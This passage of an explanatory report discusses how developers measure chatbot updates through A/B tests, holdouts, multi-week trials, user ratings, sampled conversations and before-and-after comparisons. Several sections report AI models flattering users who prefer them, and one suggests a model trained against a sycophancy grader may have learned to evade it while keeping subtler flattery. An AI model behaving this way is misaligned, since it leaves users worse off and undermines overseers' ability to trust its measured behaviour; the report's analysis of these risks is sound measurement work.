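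A plot by exposure can also mislead, because people who use a chatbot on five days in one week are mostly frequent users. Suppose an update leads occasional users to send three more messages a day and frequent users to send one fewer. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect on the first day of use is +1 message. By the fifth day of use, only frequent users remain, and the effect is −1. The plot would show a fading effect even though nobody's response had changed.

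*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an algorithm at LinkedIn that searches experiments for trends that suggest a novelty effect. The paper reports that in most of the cases the algorithm found, the experimenters had not anticipated a novelty effect. Big changes that users like to explore were especially prone to one. But the algorithm can't distinguish novelty effects from other trends with the same shape, which can appear because a test started on a weekend.

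A more reliable method compares newly exposed users with long-exposed ones. In its simplest form, the developer randomly divides users into three groups. One keeps the old version, another gets the new version from the start, and the last switches to the new version in the second week. The effect of adaptation is the difference between the two groups on the new version in that second week:

δ = T(long-exposed) − T(newly exposed).

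In the worked example, the long-exposed group is 2% below the control group in the second week, while the newly exposed group averages 2% above it. Adaptation therefore accounts for a drop of 4 points. Both exposed groups use the same version at the same time, so an outage or a holiday affects them equally.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a daily version of this design at Google. Each day they showed a new ad system to a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the old one, and compared this sample with people who had seen the new system all along. Users' willingness to click on ads changed gradually and then leveled off, in studies that usually lasted about three months. Strong long-term effects on smartphones led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half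 over two years, although a short A/B test might have favored showing more.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra group. It compares the gap between the treatment and control arms in the second period with the gap in the first:

δ = (T₂ − C₂) − (T₁ − C₁).

The worked example again gives −2 − 2 = −4 points. This method has more statistical power, but it counts any change in the effect over time as adaptation. If a new model were especially good at homework, its advantage would shrink when schools closed for the summer, and the analyst could mistake the decline for fading novelty. Sadeghi and colleagues say that seasonal effects large enough to cause serious bias are rare in practice.

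Another option is a post-period, in which the developer gives both arms the same version at the end of the test and keeps measuring. Any remaining difference must come from a change in the users. Hohnhold and colleagues found this method reliable for search ads, but it gives a result only after the test ends, which may be months too late for a rollout.

### Holdouts and the costs of waiting

A company can keep a comparison going after release by leaving a small random share of users, called a long-term holdout group, on the old version. If a product has a million weekly users and a weekly return rate that is normally 60%, a 1% holdout would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 1.4 percentage points in that rate. A 5% holdout could detect a drop of about 0.6 points.

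The company has to keep running the old model and withhold any improvements from the holdout group. That would be hard to justify if the new version fixed a safety problem. Frequent updates also make it hard to separate the effect of each one. Meta released eight versions of its character model in eight months, so a three-month holdout would have measured the combined effect of about three updates. It could have shown that they drove users away, but not which one was responsible. Starting a separate holdout for each version would help, but the company would need to run several old models at once.

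People also drop out of long tests, and not at random. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that this survivorship bias can look like a long-term effect of the treatment. A chatbot's average rating can rise because dissatisfied users have left, just as Meta's depth metric can rise when light users leave. For metrics such as messages sent, the analyst can avoid the bias by recording zero for people who leave. Missing ratings can't be filled in this way, so the team would have to contact people who had stopped using the product.

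Some researchers try to predict long-term effects instead of waiting to measure them. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) presents a method that extrapolates from short experiments and checks its estimates against effects observed later. A developer could use such a method to predict return rates several months ahead, but would still not know whether returning was good for users.

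### Randomized trials that last for weeks

Outside product testing, researchers have run trials of several weeks that ask participants about loneliness, attachment and well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

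The clearest randomized result is that people with the engaging voice spent the most time with the chatbot, an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. An A/B test with time spent as its success metric would have favored the engaging voice, although speaking may simply take longer than typing.

The results on well-being are harder to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. But the assigned version affected how long people used it, so the adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, at six minutes of use a day, it may compare a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user. The trial also had no arm without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less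 lonely overall.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialized less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. These are correlations, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. Someone having a bad month might have chatted more because of it. The researchers did randomly assign voice and topic, the subjects of the two research questions quoted in the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

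Longer surveys also can't establish cause, and they can lose most of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, to lower well-being. Of the 1,182 users in its first survey, only 439 completed the second, about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but that correction can't show whether using the service caused the lower well-being.

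### When liking fades but attachment doesn't

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, designed a trial to measure how people's responses change over time. They recruited 2,028 British adults for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to make it warmer or colder in five steps. The warm versions expressed emotion and acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user, while the cold versions were formal and avoided a relationship.

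In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions and half from people growing to like the cold ones, so novelty and primacy effects both contributed. If the lead shrank steadily, a test of one working week would have measured it at about 10 points, more than twice its final size. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions at any stage.

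The effect on attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Those who talked to the warm versions gave ratings about 6 points higher on average. They also expressed more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

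Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. More than 37,000 ratings provide strong evidence that liking fades, but the evidence that wanting grows is weaker. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants could also give up some time to say goodbye to the model at the end, and their choices did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions.

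Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who wanted the AI more while liking it less, and found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people exposed (p = 0.025). The test was one-sided, and a conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05. The result is an early sign of dependence that further trials need to confirm.

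### Flattery over three weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial suggesting that the appeal of flattery does not fade as novelty effects do. If so, running an A/B test for longer may not catch a sycophantic update. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

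Participants consistently rated the sycophantic version as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. Their feeling of being understood also grew faster with it, although the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. A longer test that relied on ratings would still have favored the sycophantic version.

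People who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, which product metrics don't cover. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version. They also became more inclined, relative to the neutral group, to seek personal advice from the AI. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with other people, in how understood they felt by others, or in intellectual humility. The difference in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was preregistered only as an exploratory measure. The result needs replication, but it is randomized evidence that users can prefer a version that leaves them slightly worse off.

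Trials of this length do not always find harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares 21 days of chatting with the companion app Replika to 21 days of word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on social health or loneliness. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. But with about 90 people per arm, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

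None of these trials shows how often people would have returned by choice. MIT and OpenAI paid participants $100 for completing their study, and the other two large trials also paid people to attend sessions on a schedule. People may also behave differently when they know that researchers are recording their conversations, according to *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on long-term chatbot use. A/B tests record what users freely choose to do but, unlike these trials, usually don't measure how the users are doing.

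### What a change in the return rate means

A fall in the return rate can reveal a regression that users never reported, because people who find a product worse often leave without complaining. It can also mean that the new version solved problems in fewer visits. Someone who gets a complete answer to a tax question on Monday may have no reason to come back on Tuesday. If daily returns fall but monthly returns hold steady, users may need fewer visits, while a fall in both suggests that they are leaving.

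A steady return rate is only weak evidence that the answers are as good as before. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* that return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. Return visits to a chatbot are probably also sparse and only weakly connected to any single response.

A rise in return visits is the most ambiguous result. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that daily, weekly or monthly return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." People do tend to return to tools that work, especially when they can easily switch to a competitor, but they may also return out of habit or dependence, or because the last answer was wrong. Dmitriev and colleagues note that when a search engine's results get worse, people search more at first and later abandon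 the engine.

Critics of A/B testing argue that it selects for whatever brings people back, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a team tests ten updates that affect the return rate in two independent ways, by changing how useful the model is and how habit-forming it is. Both effects average zero across updates, with standard deviations of 0.3 percentage points for usefulness and 0.6 for habit. If the team ships the update with the largest gain, the return rate rises by about one point on average, and about 80% of that rise comes from habit. Choosing the largest gain favors whichever effect varies more, and it may well be easier to make a model more flattering than more useful.

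OpenAI also says it wants people to accomplish what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it has a strong commercial interest in return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, when they counted in favor of the GPT-4o update. An internal memo that October set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

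To decide between these explanations, a developer has to measure something besides visits. The developer of a coding assistant could check whether the code is still in use a month later. A chatbot developer could ask a random sample of users, a week after a conversation, whether the advice worked. OpenAI's interpretation becomes more convincing if these outcomes improve along with return visits, but habit or dependence is more likely if only visits increase.

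A post-period, in which both arms have the same version, would add evidence about habit. If the treatment arm's extra visits stop, people were probably coming back for something the treatment version offered. If the visits continue, users have formed a habit or come to trust the product more. Questions like those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues could then help identify dependence by showing whether people miss the chatbot more while enjoying it less.

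These surveys can be fairly small if they reach the right people. To detect a fall in social satisfaction as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, a developer would need about 390 replies per arm. But in that trial, everyone given a chatbot discussed personal problems with it. If only one user in 20 did so in a real product, and the update affected nobody else, a survey of all users would need about 157,000 replies per arm. It makes more sense to survey people who were already discussing personal problems before the test began, including those who have since left.

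Survey results may take weeks to arrive. Until then, the return rate can still serve as a guardrail, as long as people also review any sharp, unexplained rise.

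## What ratings, regenerations and sampled conversations measure

A return rate takes days or weeks to measure, but a user can rate a response or ask for a new one within seconds. These ratings and requests cover only a small part of what a chatbot writes, and the users who make them may not be typical. To measure harms that users don't report, a developer has to sample conversations and have people or another model read them.

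### How few responses users rate

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google provides to its engineers. The 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the responses, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained a rating. The study excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so these were fairly regular users. Nam and colleagues think developers have little motivation to interrupt their work to give feedback.

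Visitors to BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, rated responses far more often. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of them rated at least one response. In ordinary conversations, they gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of responses and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. But the data cover only people who agreed to share their conversations for research, who are probably more willing than most to give feedback.

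Nearly all the reasons users gave for a thumbs-down were obvious faults, either that the response made no sense or that it was off topic. They marked only about 0.1% of responses as inappropriate, or roughly one thumbs-down in twenty. Other people would also have rated some responses differently. In an earlier evaluation reported in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), paid reviewers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

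People's own accounts of how often they rate are a poor substitute for logs. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users, and 53% of the 400 who reported how often they gave thumbs feedback said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is far above Google's 0.6%, even allowing that a single rating in a long session would count and that people who answer surveys may also like rating things.

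### How approval can rise while responses get worse

Suppose users of the old version give 240 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down for every 10,000 responses, and users of the new version give 340 and 60. The approval share, the percentage of ratings that are positive, rises from 80% to 85%. But users still give a thumbs-down to 0.6% of responses, so complaints are as common as before.

The new version could even be worse. The table shows one way to produce these ratings:

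| Per 10,000 responses | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| Share of good responses that get a thumbs-up | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Thumbs-up | 240 | 340 |
| Bad responses | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share of bad responses that get a thumbs-down | 6% | 5% |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 60 |

Here the new version gives 20% more bad responses, but it also changes which users rate responses. Perhaps its warmer tone makes satisfied users more likely to press thumbs-up and annoyed users less likely to complain. Random assignment makes the users in the two arms comparable, but not necessarily the users who choose to rate.

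The developer can partly avoid this problem by counting thumbs-down across everyone assigned to each arm, including people who never rate. The count still won't show whether users' willingness to complain has changed. To check for that, the developer can ask a random sample of users in both arms about a randomly chosen response. Some won't answer, but if 40% do, the result depends much less on who volunteers than when users rate 0.6% of responses.

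Better models can also change which problems appear in the ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They point out that as a model makes fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain, so conversations about personal problems may make up a growing share of the feedback even if they are no more common overall.

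### When users approve of harmful responses

Even if everyone gave a rating, approval would not show that a response was good for the user. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to find conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make important personal decisions for them. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than they did across all rated conversations.

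The pattern was different when users recognized the harm. Some people sent a message that Claude had written for them, then came back and expressed regret, and such conversations had a much lower approval share than average. But approval was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. People can only penalize a harm they notice, and someone who was persuaded of a conspiracy theory by a chatbot may be grateful to it.

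This evidence is observational, so Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful response. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation. The evidence is still a good reason not to treat a rising approval share as a sign that an update is safe.

### What the next message reveals

Users who never press a rating button may still reveal what they think in their next message, by thanking the assistant or telling it to try again. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each follow-up message. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so this method produced a signal for roughly 13 times as many responses as the thumbs buttons. In a sample of messages, the model's labels matched human labels 75% of the time.

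*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), from Meta's chatbot research, shows that detecting satisfaction from a user's next message works best when users are told to explain themselves. In a dataset where people had to write feedback after a bad reply, adding their next message raised a classifier's accuracy from about 75% to 95%. The improvement was much smaller on conversations with members of the public, who had no such instructions. There, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases rose from 65 to 71 out of 100. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), which checks predictions against users' own reports, likewise finds that dissatisfaction is detectable from the next message only "to some extent".

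An update can also change how people write without changing how satisfied they are. The model that Nam and colleagues used often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they removed the error logs and relabeled the remaining text. If a new coding assistant encouraged users to paste more logs, an analysis without that step would show falling satisfaction.

Negative sentiment weakly predicted who stopped using Google's assistant. The correlation between a developer's average sentiment in the first four weeks and their use in the next four was 0.15. Negative conversations were also longer, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Frustrated users may keep rephrasing a request, although a long conversation also gives users more chances to complain. Messages per conversation is therefore a poor success metric for a coding assistant.

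### Why users regenerate a response

People regenerate answers for several reasons. The answer may have been bad, or an error may have cut it off. The user may want five slogans to choose from, or be curious about what else the model can produce. A regeneration therefore isn't always a complaint, though it seems closer to one than silence does, since the user has asked for something different.

Suppose users of the old version regenerate 300 of every 10,000 responses: 120 because the answer was poor, 60 because of errors and 120 for variety. The new version eliminates the errors, but regenerations for poor answers rise by 50%, to 180. The total is still 300, so it doesn't show that more answers were poor.

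There is little direct evidence on how well regeneration predicts dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues mention it only as a signal that researchers could compare with sentiment. Nie and colleagues at Meta note that users of the company's chat characters regenerate responses, but don't list regeneration in their table of the signals they tried to predict.

A developer can remove some of the ambiguity with data it already has. It can use server logs to identify regenerations that followed an error, and it can count requests for slogans, stories and images separately, because users often want variety in those. For the rest, it could ask a random sample of people who press the button to pick from a short list of reasons. Until it has done this, a jump in regenerations is a good reason to read conversations from both arms, but an unchanged rate is weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

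### Side-by-side choices

Having a user choose between a response from the old version and one from the new removes much of the noise in thumbs ratings, because the prompt, the person and the person's mood are the same for both responses. The developer also gets a judgment on a specific pair of responses instead of waiting for somebody to volunteer a rating.

The differences between successive versions can be very small. When Meta's annotators compared early versions of its character model with their predecessors, the new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. With 80% power, distinguishing a 52.5% win rate from 50% takes about 3,100 independent comparisons, and distinguishing 50.2% from 50% takes about 490,000.

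Careless choices make these small differences even harder to see. If a version wins 60% of the comparisons that people think about, but people choose at random in a fifth of cases, its measured win rate is 58%, and the test needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons. Honest disagreement has a similar effect. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of responses where three annotators agreed. Its accuracy at predicting a single annotator's choice stayed at 59.0%, but its accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

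The method also has to avoid giving one version an advantage later in the conversation. If the chat always continues from the preferred response, the version that wins the first round shapes the rest of it. In Meta's tests, the software continued from a randomly chosen response, regardless of the annotator's preference.

None of this helps if people prefer the more harmful response, as most did when Ibrahim and colleagues let them choose between sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. A model trained to predict people's preferences may not correct for this either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over users' judgments or decisions, and generated 32 responses to each. Picking the response that Anthropic's preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of this behavior. The prompts were artificial and the grader was inconsistent, but the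 result suggests that a high preference score does not protect against this kind of harm.

### Meta's experience with user signals

Nie and colleagues tried to turn five kinds of user behavior into training signals. For each one, they trained a model to predict from the conversation whether the user would:

- continue the conversation within ten minutes;
- react with a "love" emoji;
- react with a thumbs-up;
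- react with a thumbs-down;
- write explicit feedback.

Only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up, both positive signals, were consistent enough for the team to use. It used them only to help choose the best of several candidate responses as training examples. Predictions of thumbs-down and written feedback would be more useful for detecting harm, but they were too inconsistent. The feedback itself could still work as a guardrail, because a signal that is too noisy to predict for one response can be informative when averaged over a million users.

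The team decided not to train the model directly on either signal, because the model could raise its score without giving better responses. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question that came before it. A model trained on thumbs-up would learn to give long answers immediately instead of checking what the user meant. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, when pleasantries and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

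The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied by activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, so a predictor could score well by recognizing the activity without evaluating the response. Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The same biases can distort thumbs-up rates in an A/B test. Continuation is ambiguous too, since Google's frustrated developers had the longest conversations.

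### Measuring prevalence from sampled conversations

The developer can measure how common a behavior is, including when users like it or don't notice it, by labeling a random sample of responses from each arm. A person or a language model labels each response without knowing which version wrote it. The prevalence is the share of responses that show the behavior.

As in the sample-size calculations for an imperfect classifier, a labeler with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f turns a true prevalence p into a flagged share

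q = sp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Suppose a labeler catches 80% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 12% of responses from the old version and 6% from the new one. After correcting for the labeler's errors, the estimated prevalence of sycophancy is 9.3% for the old version and 1.3% for the new one. That is a fall of 86%, although the flag rate fell by only half.

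That result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which the developer has to estimate. If people checked 500 harmless responses and found that the labeler had wrongly flagged 25 of them, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 3% to 7%. At 3%, sycophancy fell by only about two-thirds. At 6%, the new version was never sycophantic, and any higher rate would imply a negative prevalence. The developer would need people to check more labels to narrow this range, since sampling more responses from the two arms wouldn't narrow it.

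The difference in percentage points is much more stable. As long as the labeler makes the same errors in both arms, the false positives cancel, and the difference is

p₂ − p₁ = (q₂ − q₁) / (s − f).

The fall in the example is about 8 points whether the false-positive rate is 3% or 6%, so a guardrail's margin should be in percentage points rather than a relative change.

If the labeler makes different errors in each arm, the developer has to estimate its error rates separately for each one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this with 300 responses and 48 calibration examples per arm. The corrected difference could have been anything from a 15-point fall to a 20-point rise. In another of its comparisons, changing seven of the 600 labels was enough to erase the measured difference.

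The calibration examples must also resemble real traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if a labeler makes more mistakes on high-risk content, error rates from a conveniently chosen test set will be wrong, and so will any correction based on them. A chatbot developer who tested a labeler on short, tidy exchanges could badly misjudge its accuracy on a hundred-message conversation with someone in crisis.

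### Sampled conversations at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues sampled ordinary Claude traffic as well as rated conversations. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using a system that shows researchers summaries instead of users' messages. A small model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then scored the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

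The most common severe problem was the potential for a distorted view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. A developer can therefore label fewer conversations by oversampling those about personal matters.

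The screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation set, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard for a guardrail, because a labeler could meet it while regularly confusing "moderate" with "severe". An update that only made borderline cases look slightly worse to the labeler would raise the severe rate.

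The 0.076% also measures potential harm. To look for actual harm, Sharma and colleagues searched for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, because people who are harmed may not notice it or return to tell the chatbot.

### GPT-5's sycophancy figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model in August 2025, contains a rare public comparison of how often a behavior occurs in live A/B tests. It reports that sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paid users than with the most recent version of GPT-4o. The figures are based on random samples of responses from early A/B tests of GPT-5's faster model, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.

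The offline results were similar. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new model. A large improvement is more credible when two methods closely agree on it.

But OpenAI doesn't give the prevalence in either arm, the sample size or a confidence interval. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%. If OpenAI labeled 1,000 responses per arm and found sycophancy in 5% of GPT-4o's, the 95% interval around a 69% fall would run from about 46% to 82%. With 100,000 per arm, it would run from about 67% to 71%. The gap between free and paid users could be real with the larger sample but would mean little with the smaller one.

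The section on sycophancy also gives no error rates for the labeler. If OpenAI didn't correct for false positives, the true fall in sycophancy was probably larger than it reported. The reported fall could also be too large, because OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5. If it used the same grader to measure live traffic, the model may have learned to avoid what the grader recognized and kept subtler kinds of flattery. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two graders were different.

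OpenAI could have published absolute rates, as Williams and colleagues later did in their work on replayed conversations.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is an absolute figure, but it describes users, whereas the sycophancy figures describe the model. In the same October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same percentage show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap.

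The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these percentages into about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups, based on 800 million weekly users. The model's behavior in these conversations matters because so many people have them, but the counts don't measure how many people it harmed, since many users would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. To estimate harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often the model responded badly and what would have happened to those people otherwise.

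If more users in the treatment arm of an A/B test show signs of distress, the new version might be making them feel worse, or it might be making them more comfortable confiding in it. A better guardrail is the share of all assigned users who receive a harmful response.

The share of users flagged also rises when people send more messages, because one flagged message is enough to count a person for the week. This is why OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.07% of people who send 70 messages a week, as large a share as OpenAI's entire estimate. An update that led them to send 10% more messages would raise the rate by about 10%, even if nobody's condition had changed. Reporting rates for both messages and users makes this easier to spot.

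OpenAI warns that small differences in method can have a large effect on such rare events and that its estimates may change materially. Its figures for the model's responses also vary with the method. The table shows how much less often undesired responses occurred after an update on October 3, 2025:

| Type of conversation | Live traffic | Difficult prompts, automatic grader | Difficult prompts, clinicians |
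|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automatic grader compared it with the previous version of GPT-5, so the last two columns don't measure the same change. OpenAI's addendum to the system card, published the same day, contains only offline scores and no prevalence figures from live traffic.

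The live-traffic column comes closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI again gives only relative changes and does not describe an A/B test behind them. If it compared traffic from before and after the update, part of the improvement could have come from a change in who was using ChatGPT or what they were asking.

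## Before-and-after comparisons when the mix of users changes

Suppose a company releases a new model to everyone over a weekend, and the share of users who press thumbs-down rises from 5.0% the week before to 5.4% the week after. The new model may be worse, but the company may also have opened the service in another country, cut the price of a subscription, or added a feature that brings in a new kind of request. Any of these can cause a user-mix shift, a change in who uses the product or what they use it for that moves a metric even if the model stays the same.

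If group k makes up a share s of users and has a thumbs-down rate m, the overall rate is the sum of s × m over all groups. The change between two weeks has two parts:

change = Σ (s_new − s_old) × m_old + Σ s_new × (m_new − m_old).

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the change within groups. Suppose established users press thumbs-down at a rate of 4.5% and newcomers at 9.5%. If newcomers grow from 10% to 18% of users, the overall rate rises from 5.0% to 5.4%, although neither group's rate has changed. Even a change within groups could come from an outage, a school holiday or another update launched the same week. This problem later affected Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. Collecting more data doesn't remove these effects, because it reduces only random error.

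### How ChatGPT's users and uses changed

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had language models classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The table shows some of the changes they found, along with a figure on users' first names from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
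|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | almost 350 million (November 2024) | over 700 million (July 2025) |
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| Writing | 36% of messages (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| Seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| Technical help | 12% (July 2024) | about 5% (July 2025) |
| Images and other media | 2% (July 2024) | just over 7% (July 2025) |
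| Typically feminine names, among names that could be classified | 37% (January 2024) | 52% (July 2025) |

By May 2025, ChatGPT was also spreading more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Growth in new countries can change what people use it for. A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that people in different countries used ChatGPT for different needs, including health, religion, translation and earning money online. People who donate their conversations may not be typical users. Still, a model that is weak at translation would get worse ratings as more of its users asked for translations.

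Satisfaction varies widely between uses. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to detect signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each user's next message. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, but by only 2.7 to one in technical help and 1.7 to one in images and other media. Media requests spiked in April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, after OpenAI released new image tools.

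Suppose a spike of this kind raises media requests from 2% to 12% of classified interactions within a week, while the share of bad interactions among all other requests stays at 20%. The overall share of bad interactions rises from 20.3% to 22.0%. With 100,000 classified interactions per week, that rise is about nine standard errors from zero, and a team could easily blame it on a model it had just released.

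Improvements call for the same caution as regressions. Across all topics, the ratio of good to bad ChatGPT interactions rose from about three in late 2024 to more than four by July 2025. During those months the number of users doubled and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models several times, so the rise can't be credited to any one update.

Limiting a before-and-after comparison to long-standing users removes the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of changes in what the remaining users do. Chatterji and colleagues found that the fall in the share of work messages came mainly from changes within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, rather than from the arrival of new users.

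Newcomers have a larger effect on other metrics, such as messages per user, because people who signed up earlier have consistently sent more messages. Suppose a million established users send 20 messages a week each, and then 200,000 newcomers arrive who send eight each. If the established users send 5% more messages over the same period, the average still falls by about 6%, from 20 to 18.8, even though nobody is using the product less.

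### Simpson's paradox in a staged rollout

An A/B test solves these problems by comparing users over the same period, but a staged rollout can reintroduce them. Suppose a million people use a chatbot on a weekday, when 1% of them get the new model, and a different million use it on a weekend day, when half of them get it. People complain less at weekends, perhaps because they bring fewer difficult work tasks.

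| Day | Old model: users | Old model: thumbs-down | New model: users | New model: thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 990,000 | 19,800 (2.0%) | 10,000 | 240 (2.4%) |
| Weekend | 500,000 | 5,000 (1.0%) | 500,000 | 6,000 (1.2%) |
| Both days | 1,490,000 | 24,800 (1.66%) | 510,000 | 6,240 (1.22%) |

The new model's thumbs-down rate is a fifth higher than the old model's on both days, but about a quarter lower in the pooled data. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because 98% of the new model's users come from the weekend, compared with 34% of the old model's. A dashboard that tracked only the total would also make the new model look better, since the overall rate fell from 2.0% to 1.1% as the new model reached more people.

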